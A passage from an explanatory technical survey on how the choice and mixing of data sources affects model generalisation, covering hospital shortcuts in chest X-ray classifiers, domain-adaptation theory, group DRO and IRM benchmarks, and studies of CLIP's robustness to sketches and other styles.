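A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Networks could also identify which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray. A model trained on data from only one hospital can therefore also learn to recognise the source instead of the disease if, for instance, pneumonia is more common among inpatients than emergency patients.

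### How often a second hospital does harm

Compton and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using four collections of 100,000 to 243,000 X-rays each and nine labels: seven specific conditions, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second one. Pairing each of the four collections with each of the other three, for all nine labels, gave 108 comparisons.

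They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals, which should favour the second network because it had trained on data from both. They divided the test patients into four groups, with and without the condition at each hospital, and recorded each network's accuracy in the group where it did worst. This worst-group accuracy is low if a network misses most of the sick patients at one hospital, even if its average accuracy is high.

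Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. The larger training set had presumably helped in some of the others, so Compton and colleagues repeated the experiment with its size held fixed. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of comparisons.

To check whether the shortcut was responsible, they compared patients for whom it gives the right answer with those for whom it gives the wrong one. In the effusion example, the shortcut works for CheXpert patients with an effusion and PadChest patients without one, and fails for everyone else. A network that starts using the shortcut should become more accurate on the first set and less accurate on the second. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell.

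The networks certainly had access to information about the source. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal image representations of networks trained only to detect disease. The classifier identified the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals absent from the network's training data. The team also trained networks on only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image, and these identified which of four collections the image came from 73% of the time.

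Adding another hospital's data almost always improved performance on cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but usually reduced it on pneumonia, although the rates of both conditions differed widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from using the hospital's identity as a cue. For most conditions, the change in performance was also worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

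Low predicted probabilities may be a simpler explanation for part of that last effect. Worst-group accuracy was often very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia and 36% for cardiomegaly. When few training patients have a disease, a network rarely predicts a probability above 50%, so it misses most of the sick patients. Adding a hospital with few cases lowers the predicted probabilities further, and a lower cut-off might recover much of the lost accuracy. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because lower probabilities should make a network more accurate on healthy patients at both hospitals, including those for whom the shortcut is wrong.

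### Why balancing does not always help

One remedy is to make the disease equally common in the data from both hospitals, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding a second hospital had done harm. In 33 of the 47, training on the balanced data from both hospitals also gave better results than training on the original hospital alone, but in the other 14, adding the second hospital still did harm.

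Balancing can throw away a lot of data. PadChest has about 100,000 X-rays, and about 6,000 of them show an effusion. To raise that share to CheXpert's 40.3%, a team would have to discard about 85,000 healthy X-rays and keep 15,000 in total. This loss of data probably explains why balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding a hospital had not done harm.

With balancing, 27% of all comparisons still came out worse than training on one hospital. This fell to 16% when Compton and colleagues also held the size of the training set fixed, so lost data explains some of the failures but not all of them. They didn't test giving some patients more weight instead of discarding others, but they cite earlier work in which weighting did about as well.

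They offer a second explanation, based on earlier theoretical work. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can still be linked among images that look alike. For example, suppose a disease makes an X-ray one unit brighter, and hospital A's scanner also makes every image one unit brighter than hospital B's:

| Patient | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 |
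| Diseased, hospital B | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 1 |
| Diseased, hospital A | 2 |

Even if half the patients at each hospital are diseased, an image with a brightness of 1 could show a diseased patient from B or a healthy one from A. If nothing else in the image indicates which hospital it came from, a model has to misclassify one of these groups. If the image also has a clear mark of its hospital, the model can correct for the difference between scanners and classify both groups correctly.

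Recognising the source can therefore be useful once the data are balanced, and the experiments give this some support. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Predicting the hospital from a network's internal representations was also least accurate for networks trained on that condition, at 93% instead of 99%. But this is a single condition, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

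### When a source supplies only one label

The link between source and label is strongest when a source contains only one label, as in the breast-screening study by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues. Every normal scan came from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, so every training scan from the two outside collections was abnormal. The team had no normal scans from outside the programme, so it could not have balanced the sources.

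Only 149 of the screening programme's 5,997 exams were suspicious, while the outside collections had more than 1,600 cases each, so most of the abnormal scans in the enlarged training set came from them. One outside collection consisted of scanned film and the other of digital images. The researchers prepared all the images in the same way, but a classifier could still identify which collection an image came from at least 98.8% of the time.

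The models trained with outside data lost accuracy on screening patients mainly because they missed more abnormal cases. At a fixed cut-off, they detected 53–55% of the suspicious scans, compared with 66% for the original model. The proportion of normal scans they classified correctly hardly changed. A shortcut would produce this pattern, since suspicious scans from the screening programme lack the traits of the outside collections.

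Another of the study's results is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues tested the models on sets that included abnormal scans from the outside collections. A model that relied on recognising outside scans should have done very well on these sets, because every outside scan was abnormal, but the AUC was only about 0.65. The outside collections also contain more obvious tumours than a screening programme normally finds, so the models may instead have learned to look for the wrong kind of abnormality. The study therefore doesn't establish that a shortcut caused the loss of accuracy.

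A more direct way to look for a shortcut is to check which parts of an image a model uses. Erukude (2024), in *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, describes an investigation of 13 neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The investigators made heat maps of the areas that most influenced each prediction. In the examples shown, only a few maps highlighted the lungs. Many highlighted areas outside them, and some overlapped with text printed on the image. The networks had classified these X-rays correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

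Heat maps show where the useful information was but don't identify it, so a mark outside the lungs could indicate a hospital, a scanner or something about the patient. Erukude also describes a test that doesn't need heat maps. Researchers cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image and train a network on the patches alone. In an earlier comparison of object-recognition collections, networks trained this way beat chance on every collection tested. The effect was largest for collections photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-20, which shows household objects on a plain background. If a blank patch predicts the label, a model trained on the whole image can score well without recognising the object.

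## Can a training method work out which sources matter, or make up for missing ones?

A training method can sometimes work out which sources matter, but usually only with target data or outside knowledge. It can't make up for a part of the target population that no source contains, unless its assumptions about that part are right. Several theorems establish these limits. In experiments, specialised methods have rarely beaten ordinary training by much.

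### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David and colleagues proved that every classifier h in a given class of rules satisfies

e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

Here e_S(h) is the classifier's error on the source and e_T(h) its error on the target.

The middle term, ½d, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. If two rules disagree on 5% of archive photographs and 25% of farm photographs, ½d is at least 0.20.

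The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule can achieve. It is large if similar cases are labelled differently in the source and the target, for example when volunteers count sunburnt leaves as diseased.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. Wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is also wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

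A team can estimate the distance without task labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If the classifier's accuracy is a, ½d is roughly 2a − 1. The team can't estimate λ this way because it depends on task labels from the target.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example that can be adapted to leaves. Suppose symptoms have a severity score, spread evenly from 0 to 2 in the archive and from 0 to 1 on farms, and a leaf counts as diseased above 0.5. The possible rules are cut-offs on this score. Cut-offs of 0 and 1 disagree on every farm leaf but only half the archive leaves, so ½d is 0.5 and the bound never falls below 50%. But a misplaced cut-off misclassifies at most twice as large a share of farm leaves as of archive leaves, so a classifier with a 1% error on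 the archive has an error of at most 2% on farms.

### The bound for weighted sources

With several sources, a team can apply the same bound to their mixture:

e_T(h) ≤ Σ wᵢeᵢ(h) + ½d(P_w, T) + λ_w

P_w is the mixture with weights wᵢ, and λ_w is the joint error of the best single rule for that mixture and the target. A mixture can be much closer to the target than any of its sources. If half the target photographs resemble the archive's and half resemble the farms', an equal mixture of the two sources matches the target, even though each source alone is far from it.

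The weights also affect random error, so the team can't choose them only to minimise the distance. The random error in the weighted average is proportional to √(Σ wᵢ²/nᵢ), where nᵢ is the number of examples from source i. With 10,000 archive photographs and 100 farm photographs, weighting every photograph equally gives about 0.01, while putting all the weight on the farm photographs gives 0.1. Ben-David and colleagues derived the weight that balances distance against random error in their bound. When they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative opinions in text, intermediate weights did better than using only the source, using only the target, or weighting every example equally.

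Reweighting the sources cannot fill a coverage gap. Suppose a fifth of the target photographs show wet leaves and none of the source photographs do. If the class contains two rules that agree on all dry leaves and disagree on all wet ones, ½d is at least 0.2 for every mixture of the sources.

### Combining finished models

Sometimes a team has a trained model from each source but no longer has the data. *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) showed that averaging the models' outputs with fixed weights, a natural solution, can fail badly.

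In their example, source A contains only the input a, whose correct output is 1, and source B contains only the input b, whose correct output is 0. A's model always outputs 1 and B's always outputs 0, so each is perfect on its own source. In the target, a and b are equally common. A weighted average of the two models that gives A's model a weight of z always outputs z. Its error is 1 − z on a and z on b, so its average error is ½ whatever z is.

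Their alternative is to let the weights depend on the input:

h(x) = Σ λᵢPᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) / Σ λⱼPⱼ(x)

Here hᵢ is the model from source i, λᵢ is that source's share of the target, and Pᵢ(x) is the probability that the source produces the input x. In the example, the prediction for a now comes only from A's model, and the prediction for b only from B's. For the plant-disease team, suppose grey paper behind a leaf is 50 times as common in the archive as on farms, and 5% of the photographs in use come from the archive. For a leaf on grey paper, the archive's model gets a weight of (0.05 × 50)/(0.05 × 50 + 0.95), or 72%.

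If each model has an expected loss of at most ε on its own source, the combined model's loss on the target is also at most ε. This holds when the target is a mixture of the sources and the team knows each source's share. Mansour and colleagues proved that even when the shares are unknown, some set of weights keeps the loss to about ε on every possible mixture. However, their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that the weights exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) describes how to find them as a difficult question that the original work left open. Equal weights are easy to use, but with k sources they only guarantee a loss of at most kε.

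A follow-up paper, *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), extends the guarantee to targets that aren't mixtures of the sources. It uses Rényi divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. For the orders that such guarantees need, the divergence is infinite if the target contains inputs that no source could produce, so the guarantee doesn't cover the wet leaves.

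### Using every source with the right weights

Adding a source can do harm, as the hospital experiments showed, so many methods discard sources that look too different. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, proved that if the sources are weighted correctly, the best choice is to use every available example from all of them.

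The reason is simple. A source's contribution to the bias depends only on its total weight. Spreading the same total over more examples leaves the bias unchanged and reduces the variance. For a single source with N₁ examples, the best weight for each one, relative to a target example, is

w = 1/(1 + tN₁)

where t is the squared difference between the source's parameter and the target's, scaled by how much a single example reveals about the parameter. However many examples the source has, together they never count as more than 1/t target examples. For the leaves from the next valley, this is the limit of 39 local leaves.

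With several sources, the best weights also depend on the direction of each source's bias. If one source's parameters are too high and another's too low, their errors partly cancel, so the best weight for the two together can be higher than for either alone.

The theorem assumes that the sources are close to the target, within a distance that shrinks as the target sample grows. A bigger difficulty is that t depends on the target's true parameter, which the team is trying to learn. Zhang, Chu and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts by training on the target data alone. It uses the resulting model to estimate the weights, trains again with the weighted sources, and repeats. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this finds the best weights.

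Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, found a similar ceiling for classifiers. In one class of problems they studied, the source's decision boundary is tilted relative to the target's. Up to a constant factor, m source examples are then worth

s²/(1/m + τ²)

target examples, where s is the strength of the source's signal in the target's direction and τ is the largest possible tilt. If s is 1 and τ is 0.1, the formula gives 50 for 100 source examples, 99 for 10,000, and never more than 100. Beyond that point, the team knows the source almost perfectly but still doesn't know how it relates to the target.

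Weighting can also be the wrong way to handle a source. If a source's labels are systematically reversed, a team could flip them and get an accurate classifier. Chen and Feng proved that no set of non-negative weights can do nearly as well for the type of classifier they studied, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

### When the data cannot reveal the weights

Hanneke and Kpotufe studied learning from N sources with n examples each, where the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. They proved that even in this seemingly easy case, if N is large enough, no method that uses only the data can guarantee a lower error rate than the target data alone would give. But a method that is also given a ranking of the sources by relevance can make the error as small as desired.

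For example, suppose a model only has to learn whether a certain spot pattern means disease. One source labels the pattern reliably, 1,000 others label it almost at random, and each has ten photographs of it. The reliable source labels all ten "diseased", but by chance about one of the other 1,000 will do the same, and about one will label all ten "healthy". The labels alone don't show which of these sources is reliable. Pooling the labels doesn't help either, because the number of "diseased" labels among 10,000 random ones typically varies by about 50, which hides the ten reliable ones.

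More photographs per source would make the reliable source easier to identify, unless the number of unreliable sources also rose steeply. With 20 photographs each, it would take about a million random sources to cause the same confusion.

The 2020 theorem covered only very small sources. It required n < 2/β − 1, where β is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when labels are less noisy. If β is 0.5, each source can have only one or two examples. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, removed this restriction and proved that the problem can persist however large each source is. Their condition on the number of sources is

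N ≥ n^(nβ/(1−β))

With β = 0.5, this is nⁿ. For sources of ten examples, the proof needs ten billion sources, of which roughly one in 2,000 is a good match for the target. For sources of 100 examples, it needs 10²⁰⁰. The theorem rules out a universal method, but it doesn't show that real teams will fail, because no team will ever have that many sources.

In the same setting, pooling all the data comes close to the best possible error rate if N grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n. Pooling also works well if the labels have little noise, or if a fixed fraction of the sources, such as half, are close to the target. No one has yet settled what happens between these cases and the astronomical numbers above. Even in the hard case that Hanneke and Xu constructed, the error of pooling falls as the number of sources rises, although more slowly than for a method that is given the list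 of good sources.

All of this assumes that a single classifier is best for every source. If the right answer differs between sources, far fewer of them can cause problems.

### Two sources can be enough

*The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (Chakraborty and Maity, 2026) examines how to estimate parameters, such as averages or regression coefficients, that may differ between sources. It compares the best method that is given a limit on each source's bias with methods that aren't. The cost of adaptation is the worst-case ratio of the uninformed method's squared error to the informed method's.

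With one source, the cost is at most a logarithmic factor, since the team only has to decide whether the source is close enough to use. With any fixed number of sources from two upwards, the cost for the best uninformed method is, up to a constant,

max(n/(d × n₀), 1)

where n is the number of examples in each source, n₀ the number from the target, and d the number of parameters. With 10 parameters and 100 target examples, sources of up to 1,000 examples carry no real cost. At 100,000 examples each, the cost is around 100.

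The leaf measurements show how not knowing which source matches can increase error. Suppose two neighbouring valleys offer 10,000 leaves each, their averages differ by 1 mm, and one of them matches the team's valley exactly. If the team knew which one, it could pool those leaves with its own 100 and get a squared error of 100/10,100, or about 0.01. But its own average has a standard error of 1 mm, as large as the difference between the valleys, so it can't reliably tell which one matches. If it uses the midpoint of the two valleys' averages instead, the squared error is 0.25, about 25 times as large.

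That is still only a quarter of the error from its own leaves alone, which is 1.00. A high cost of adaptation therefore means that someone who knew more could have gained far more from the sources, not that the sources did harm.

This result seems to conflict with the finding that a small number of sources is easy to handle. Chakraborty and Maity attribute the difference to the settings, since the earlier theorems concern classification and give the sources and the target equal numbers of examples. When n equals n₀, the formula above also gives 1. The problem arises when the sources are much larger than the target sample, which is usually why people want to use them.

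### What a ranking adds

With ten sources, there are 1,024 possible subsets to use alongside the target data. If the team knows how the sources rank by relevance, it only has to decide how many of the top-ranked ones to include, from none to all ten, which leaves 11 options.

Chakraborty and Maity's method for this case adds the sources one at a time, in order. At each step it calculates a region that should contain the true parameters if the sources added so far have little bias. It stops before adding a source that would leave the regions with no point in common, which is a sign that the source has moved the estimate too far. If the ranking is correct, not knowing in advance how many sources to use increases the error by only a logarithmic factor. Testing each of the 11 options on held-out target data would not generally achieve this, because a small held-out sample is too noisy to choose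 between them.

The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that mistakes matter mainly if they move a source across the line between those worth using and those not worth using. A team might rank sources by date if conditions change slowly, or by how similar their equipment is. Such guesses can be wrong. In Shen and colleagues' census experiment, geographic distance was a poor guide to which states' data would help.

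Other knowledge about the sources can also help. Chakraborty and Maity consider sources that fall into a few groups, with similar parameters within each group, and harmful sources that differ enough from the target for a simple test to detect them.

A team with no such knowledge can still limit the harm from a bad source. Chen and Feng designed a procedure that trains a classifier with the source data and then checks it on separate target data. Under their assumptions about the target, the procedure's error rate is at most a logarithmic factor worse than that of training on the target data alone, however misleading the source is.

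### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for the wrong proportions in the training data. It multiplies each example's loss by

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_train(x)

so that examples count more if they are more common in use than in training. For the plant-disease classifier, each archive photograph gets a weight of 0.05/0.70, or 0.07, and each farm photograph gets 0.95/0.30, or 3.17. With these weights, the held-out test gives the classifier's true accuracy in use.

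The correction makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². For 10,000 photographs with these weights, it is about 3,300.

The loss is much greater if an important kind of example is rare. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 photographs show wet leaves, but wet leaves make up a fifth of the photographs the model is used on. Each of the ten gets a weight of 200, and the effective sample size falls to about 250. If there are no photographs of wet leaves at all, the formula divides by zero. In practice, the software would weight the photographs of dry leaves as usual and give no warning.

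Importance weighting also assumes pure covariate shift, so it can't correct for a source in which the same leaf would get a different label. The team also has to know the ratio w(x) or estimate it, for example with a classifier trained to distinguish training photographs from those the model receives in use.

Weighting training examples may have little effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton showed in 2019 that the influence of these weights on a network's predictions tends to fade as training continues. A network that can fit every training example can reduce the weighted loss almost to zero with very different weights.

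### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is for teams that don't know what proportion of each group to expect in use. It minimises the error on the worst-performing group, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over the training data. During training, it repeatedly measures the loss on each group and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss.

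Suppose the plant-disease team can choose between two classifiers:

| Classifier | Error on archive | Error on farms | Average in training (70:30) | Average in use (5:95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| B | 12% | 18% | 13.8% | 17.7% |

Ordinary training selects A, while group DRO selects B. B's error in use is at most 18% for any mixture of archive and farm photographs, because the average error over a mixture can't exceed the error on the worst group. This guarantee covers every distribution in the convex hull of the groups, which is the set of all their mixtures.

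Group DRO's protection doesn't extend to wet leaves, since no group contains them. The method also requires each training example to be marked with its group. A group with many wrong labels can receive most of the weight because no classifier does well on it.

### Looking for rules that hold everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky developed with David Lopez-Paz, Léon Bottou and Ishaan Gulrajani, is meant to work on new sources outside the hull. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best for every training source. If the best use of a feature changes from source to source, the feature is probably spurious, and the method should drop it.

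Their best-known demonstration uses images of handwritten digits, which a model must sort into low and high. The researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in the other. A model trained in the ordinary way therefore relies mainly on colour. In the test data, colour predicts the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy fell to about 17% with ordinary training and 67% with IRM.

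The demonstration depends on the difference between 80% and 90%. If colour had predicted the label equally well at both sources, it would have looked as dependable as shape, and IRM would have had no basis for dropping it. The training sources therefore have to differ in the same respect as the future ones. If two archives both showed diseased leaves on grey paper and healthy ones on white, IRM could not use them to identify the paper as irrelevant.

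In theory, the number of sources matters too. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved for a simple linear model that IRM can fail unless there are more training sources than spurious features. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem shows that even when one classifier is best everywhere, which is the situation IRM is designed for, it may be impossible to tell from the data which sources to rely on.

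### Tests on real data

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for generalising to new sources, but had tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared them in a benchmark called DomainBed, which gives every method the same network design and the same amount of tuning. It has seven image datasets, each with several domains, and tests every method on a domain left out of training.

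Under these conditions, no method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. Many reported gains had apparently come from weak baselines or from tuning on the test domain, which a team can't do without data from that domain.

In the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues also compared ordinary training with group DRO and IRM:

| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
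|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, accuracy on the worst group | 56 | 70 | 66 |
| Tumour images, accuracy at a new hospital | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32 | 31 | 30 |
| Wildlife photographs, macro-F1 at new cameras | 31 | 24 | 15 |

The only clear improvement was on toxic comments, where all the groups occur in the training data and only their proportions are a problem. Neither method helped on tumour images or wildlife photographs, where the test source was missing from training. The differences on tumour images are small compared with the variation between training runs, but the drop on wildlife photographs is too large to dismiss.

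More recent work has found gains when some target labels are available. Zhang, Chu and colleagues tested their weighting algorithm on Office-Home and DomainNet, two of the DomainBed datasets. The version of DomainNet they used has about 365,000 images in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick sketches. With ten labelled target images per category, the algorithm beat strong competing methods by an average of 1.4 percentage points on Office-Home and 1.3 on DomainNet. These gains are modest, and they don't affect the DomainBed result, because DomainBed's methods had no target data to learn from.

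*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang, Katabi and Ghassemi, 2023) is a larger comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. The methods improved accuracy on the worst-performing group when the training data contained a spurious correlation or too few examples of some label. They brought little or no improvement when some groups were missing from the training data altogether.

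## Does training on web-scale image data remove the dependence on sources?

Training on web-scale image data does not remove the dependence on sources. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images are much more accurate on drawings and unusual photographs than older models were, largely because the web contains many of both. When researchers removed drawings or particular objects from the training data, accuracy on them fell sharply, even though tens of millions of other images remained.

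The best-known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the web. One network converts each image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each caption. Training makes an image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images zero-shot. To tell dogs from cats, it compares an image with the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closer match.

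Typical ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only 6. It also had high effective robustness on sketches and on ObjectNet's photos of household objects in unusual positions. Years of work on training methods had not produced comparable robustness. CLIP's training set was more than 300 times the size of ImageNet's, so scale seemed to have solved distribution shift.

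### Five possible explanations

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: training set size, training distribution, captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

Earlier experiments had already ruled out dataset size as an explanation for effective robustness. Training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy on both the original and shifted test distributions, but the relationship between the two accuracies stays the same, so its effective robustness doesn't change.

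To test the role of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs and this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs and their category labels. In a plot of accuracy under distribution shift against ImageNet accuracy, both models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP.

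They then tried the reverse, using 15 million Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection, on which CLIP does become more robust. They trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

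Different test phrases changed accuracy, but affected robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Training on ImageNet photographs with objectives similar to CLIP's added little or no robustness. The remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training distribution. The YFCC experiment supports this explanation directly, but doesn't show which property of the distribution matters.

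### Six web sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained separate CLIP models on data from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from general web pages. One of the two, LAION, consists of captioned images from Common Crawl. Each source supplied 5 to 15 million images.

No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNetV2, all six sources produced the same line. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

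Nguyen and colleagues then combined sources, hoping that a model would inherit the strengths of each, but it did not. A model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had an effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million images gave the same result, and changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

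They also found a way to estimate a mixture's robustness without training on it. If a team already has one model for each source, it can average their outputs with equal weights. The averaged outputs fall on the same line as those of a single model trained on equal amounts of data from both sources.

### Training without drawings

The web contains many drawings, so CLIP's accuracy on sketches might show only that it had trained on sketches. An earlier experiment removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or about 12 million, were "renditions" in the same styles as the test images, such as drawings, paintings and clip art.

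To remove the styles themselves, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers to accept only high-confidence images, at 98% precision on a validation set. From about 200 million images, they built separate collections of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images of the wrong kind.

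They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each:

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The last row is the better comparison because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. The last model's training data differs from the first's only in that renditions replaced some of the natural images. This more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

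Leaving out renditions caused a proportionally similar loss for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore expect the loss to persist at larger scales, although they could not test this at the size of CLIP's original training set.

Natural images helped models recognise drawings. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The best overall mixture had a ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 3:1, but the paper's text and a chart caption differ on which half of that range is best.

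Some newer work assumes that CLIP's training data already includes most of the styles used in tests. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses "unlearning", which removes the influence of selected data from a trained model, to simulate styles that are new to the model.

### When seeing some sketches is worse than seeing none

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled both the styles and the objects in the training data. They started with mostly natural photographs of every object class, then added DomainNet images in other styles, including clip art, paintings and sketches. They kept the training sets comparable in size.

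The test images were sketches of one group of classes, and the model had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes. The training data differed as follows:

| Added to the natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other answer options | 19.2% |
| Sketches of things that were not answer options | 27.1% |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
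| Other styles and sketches of the other answer options | 28.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of things that were not answer options | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of all the answer options | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen no sketches from DomainNet. The model generalised to a new style, but the gain closed less than half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%.

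In the fifth row, adding sketches of some objects surprisingly made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches of others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. Suppose the training data contain photographs of cats and dogs, but the only sketches are of cats. The sketch style then predicts the label "cat". When the model has to classify a sketch of a dog as either a cat or a dog, the style counts as evidence for "cat".

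If the added sketches show only teapots and "teapot" isn't an answer option, the shortcut can't produce a wrong answer. The model can still learn how sketches relate to photographs. The sixth row fits this explanation, though it isn't a perfect control because those sketches came from a different collection.

The harm was small. Accuracy fell by 2 points for sketches and was nearly unchanged for clip art, going from 27.4% to 27.6%. The missed benefit was larger, since sketches of other things raised accuracy by about 7 points.

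Generalisation almost completely failed for one style, the rough doodles of Quickdraw. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected the captions, half of which mentioned the style, but removing those mentions did not help. Doodles activated fewer of the neurons that mattered for the same object in other styles, so the model seems to have learned doodles largely as a separate task.

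These experiments used base collections of roughly 0.5 to 10 million images, far fewer than CLIP's. In them, CLIP models consistently did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures of styles. This qualifies the conclusion of Fang and colleagues, since captions may contribute something even if the choice of images matters more.

### Why mixing can both help and dilute

Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing sources dilutes robustness, while Kempf and colleagues found that a diverse mixture improves it. The findings are compatible because the two studies used different baselines. Nguyen and colleagues compared each mixture with the best single source for a given test, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared theirs with natural photographs alone, which are a poor source for a test on sketches.

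A simplified two-class model from Nguyen and colleagues shows how both can be true. It represents each source and each test as a direction in space. If two tests are equally noisy, then

probit(accuracy on sketches) = slope × probit(accuracy on photographs)

slope = cos(angle between source and sketches) / cos(angle between source and photographs)

The probit transformation also made the lines straight in the earlier comparisons. The number of training examples cancels out of the slope, so more data from one source raises both accuracies without changing the relation between them.

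For example, the photograph test could be at 0° and the sketch test at 60°. Source A contains only photographs and is at 0°. Source B is at 30°, halfway between the two tests. An equal mixture of A and B points in the average direction, 15°.

| Training data | Slope | Accuracy on sketches if accuracy on photographs is 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.50 | 69% |
| Equal mixture | 0.73 | 77% |
| Source B | 1.00 | 84% |

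On sketches, adding B to A raises the score by 8 points, while adding A to B lowers it by 7.

A team that doesn't know which shift it will face can't easily follow the advice to use only the best source. Shutterstock was best for sketches and Reddit for household objects, so a team expecting both kinds of image has a reason to mix the two sources, even though the mixture won't match the better source on either test. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several kinds of shift and taking more data from the better ones, instead of sampling at random from all available data.

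### How often a concept appears

Even within a familiar style, accuracy depends on how many training images show the object. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) measured this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, using five training collections, 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text. It counted a training example only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture.

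For CLIP, the relation was approximately

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

so each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If b were 10 points, going from 100 examples of a bird to 1,000 would raise accuracy by 10 points. The next 10 points would take another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that another 90,000.

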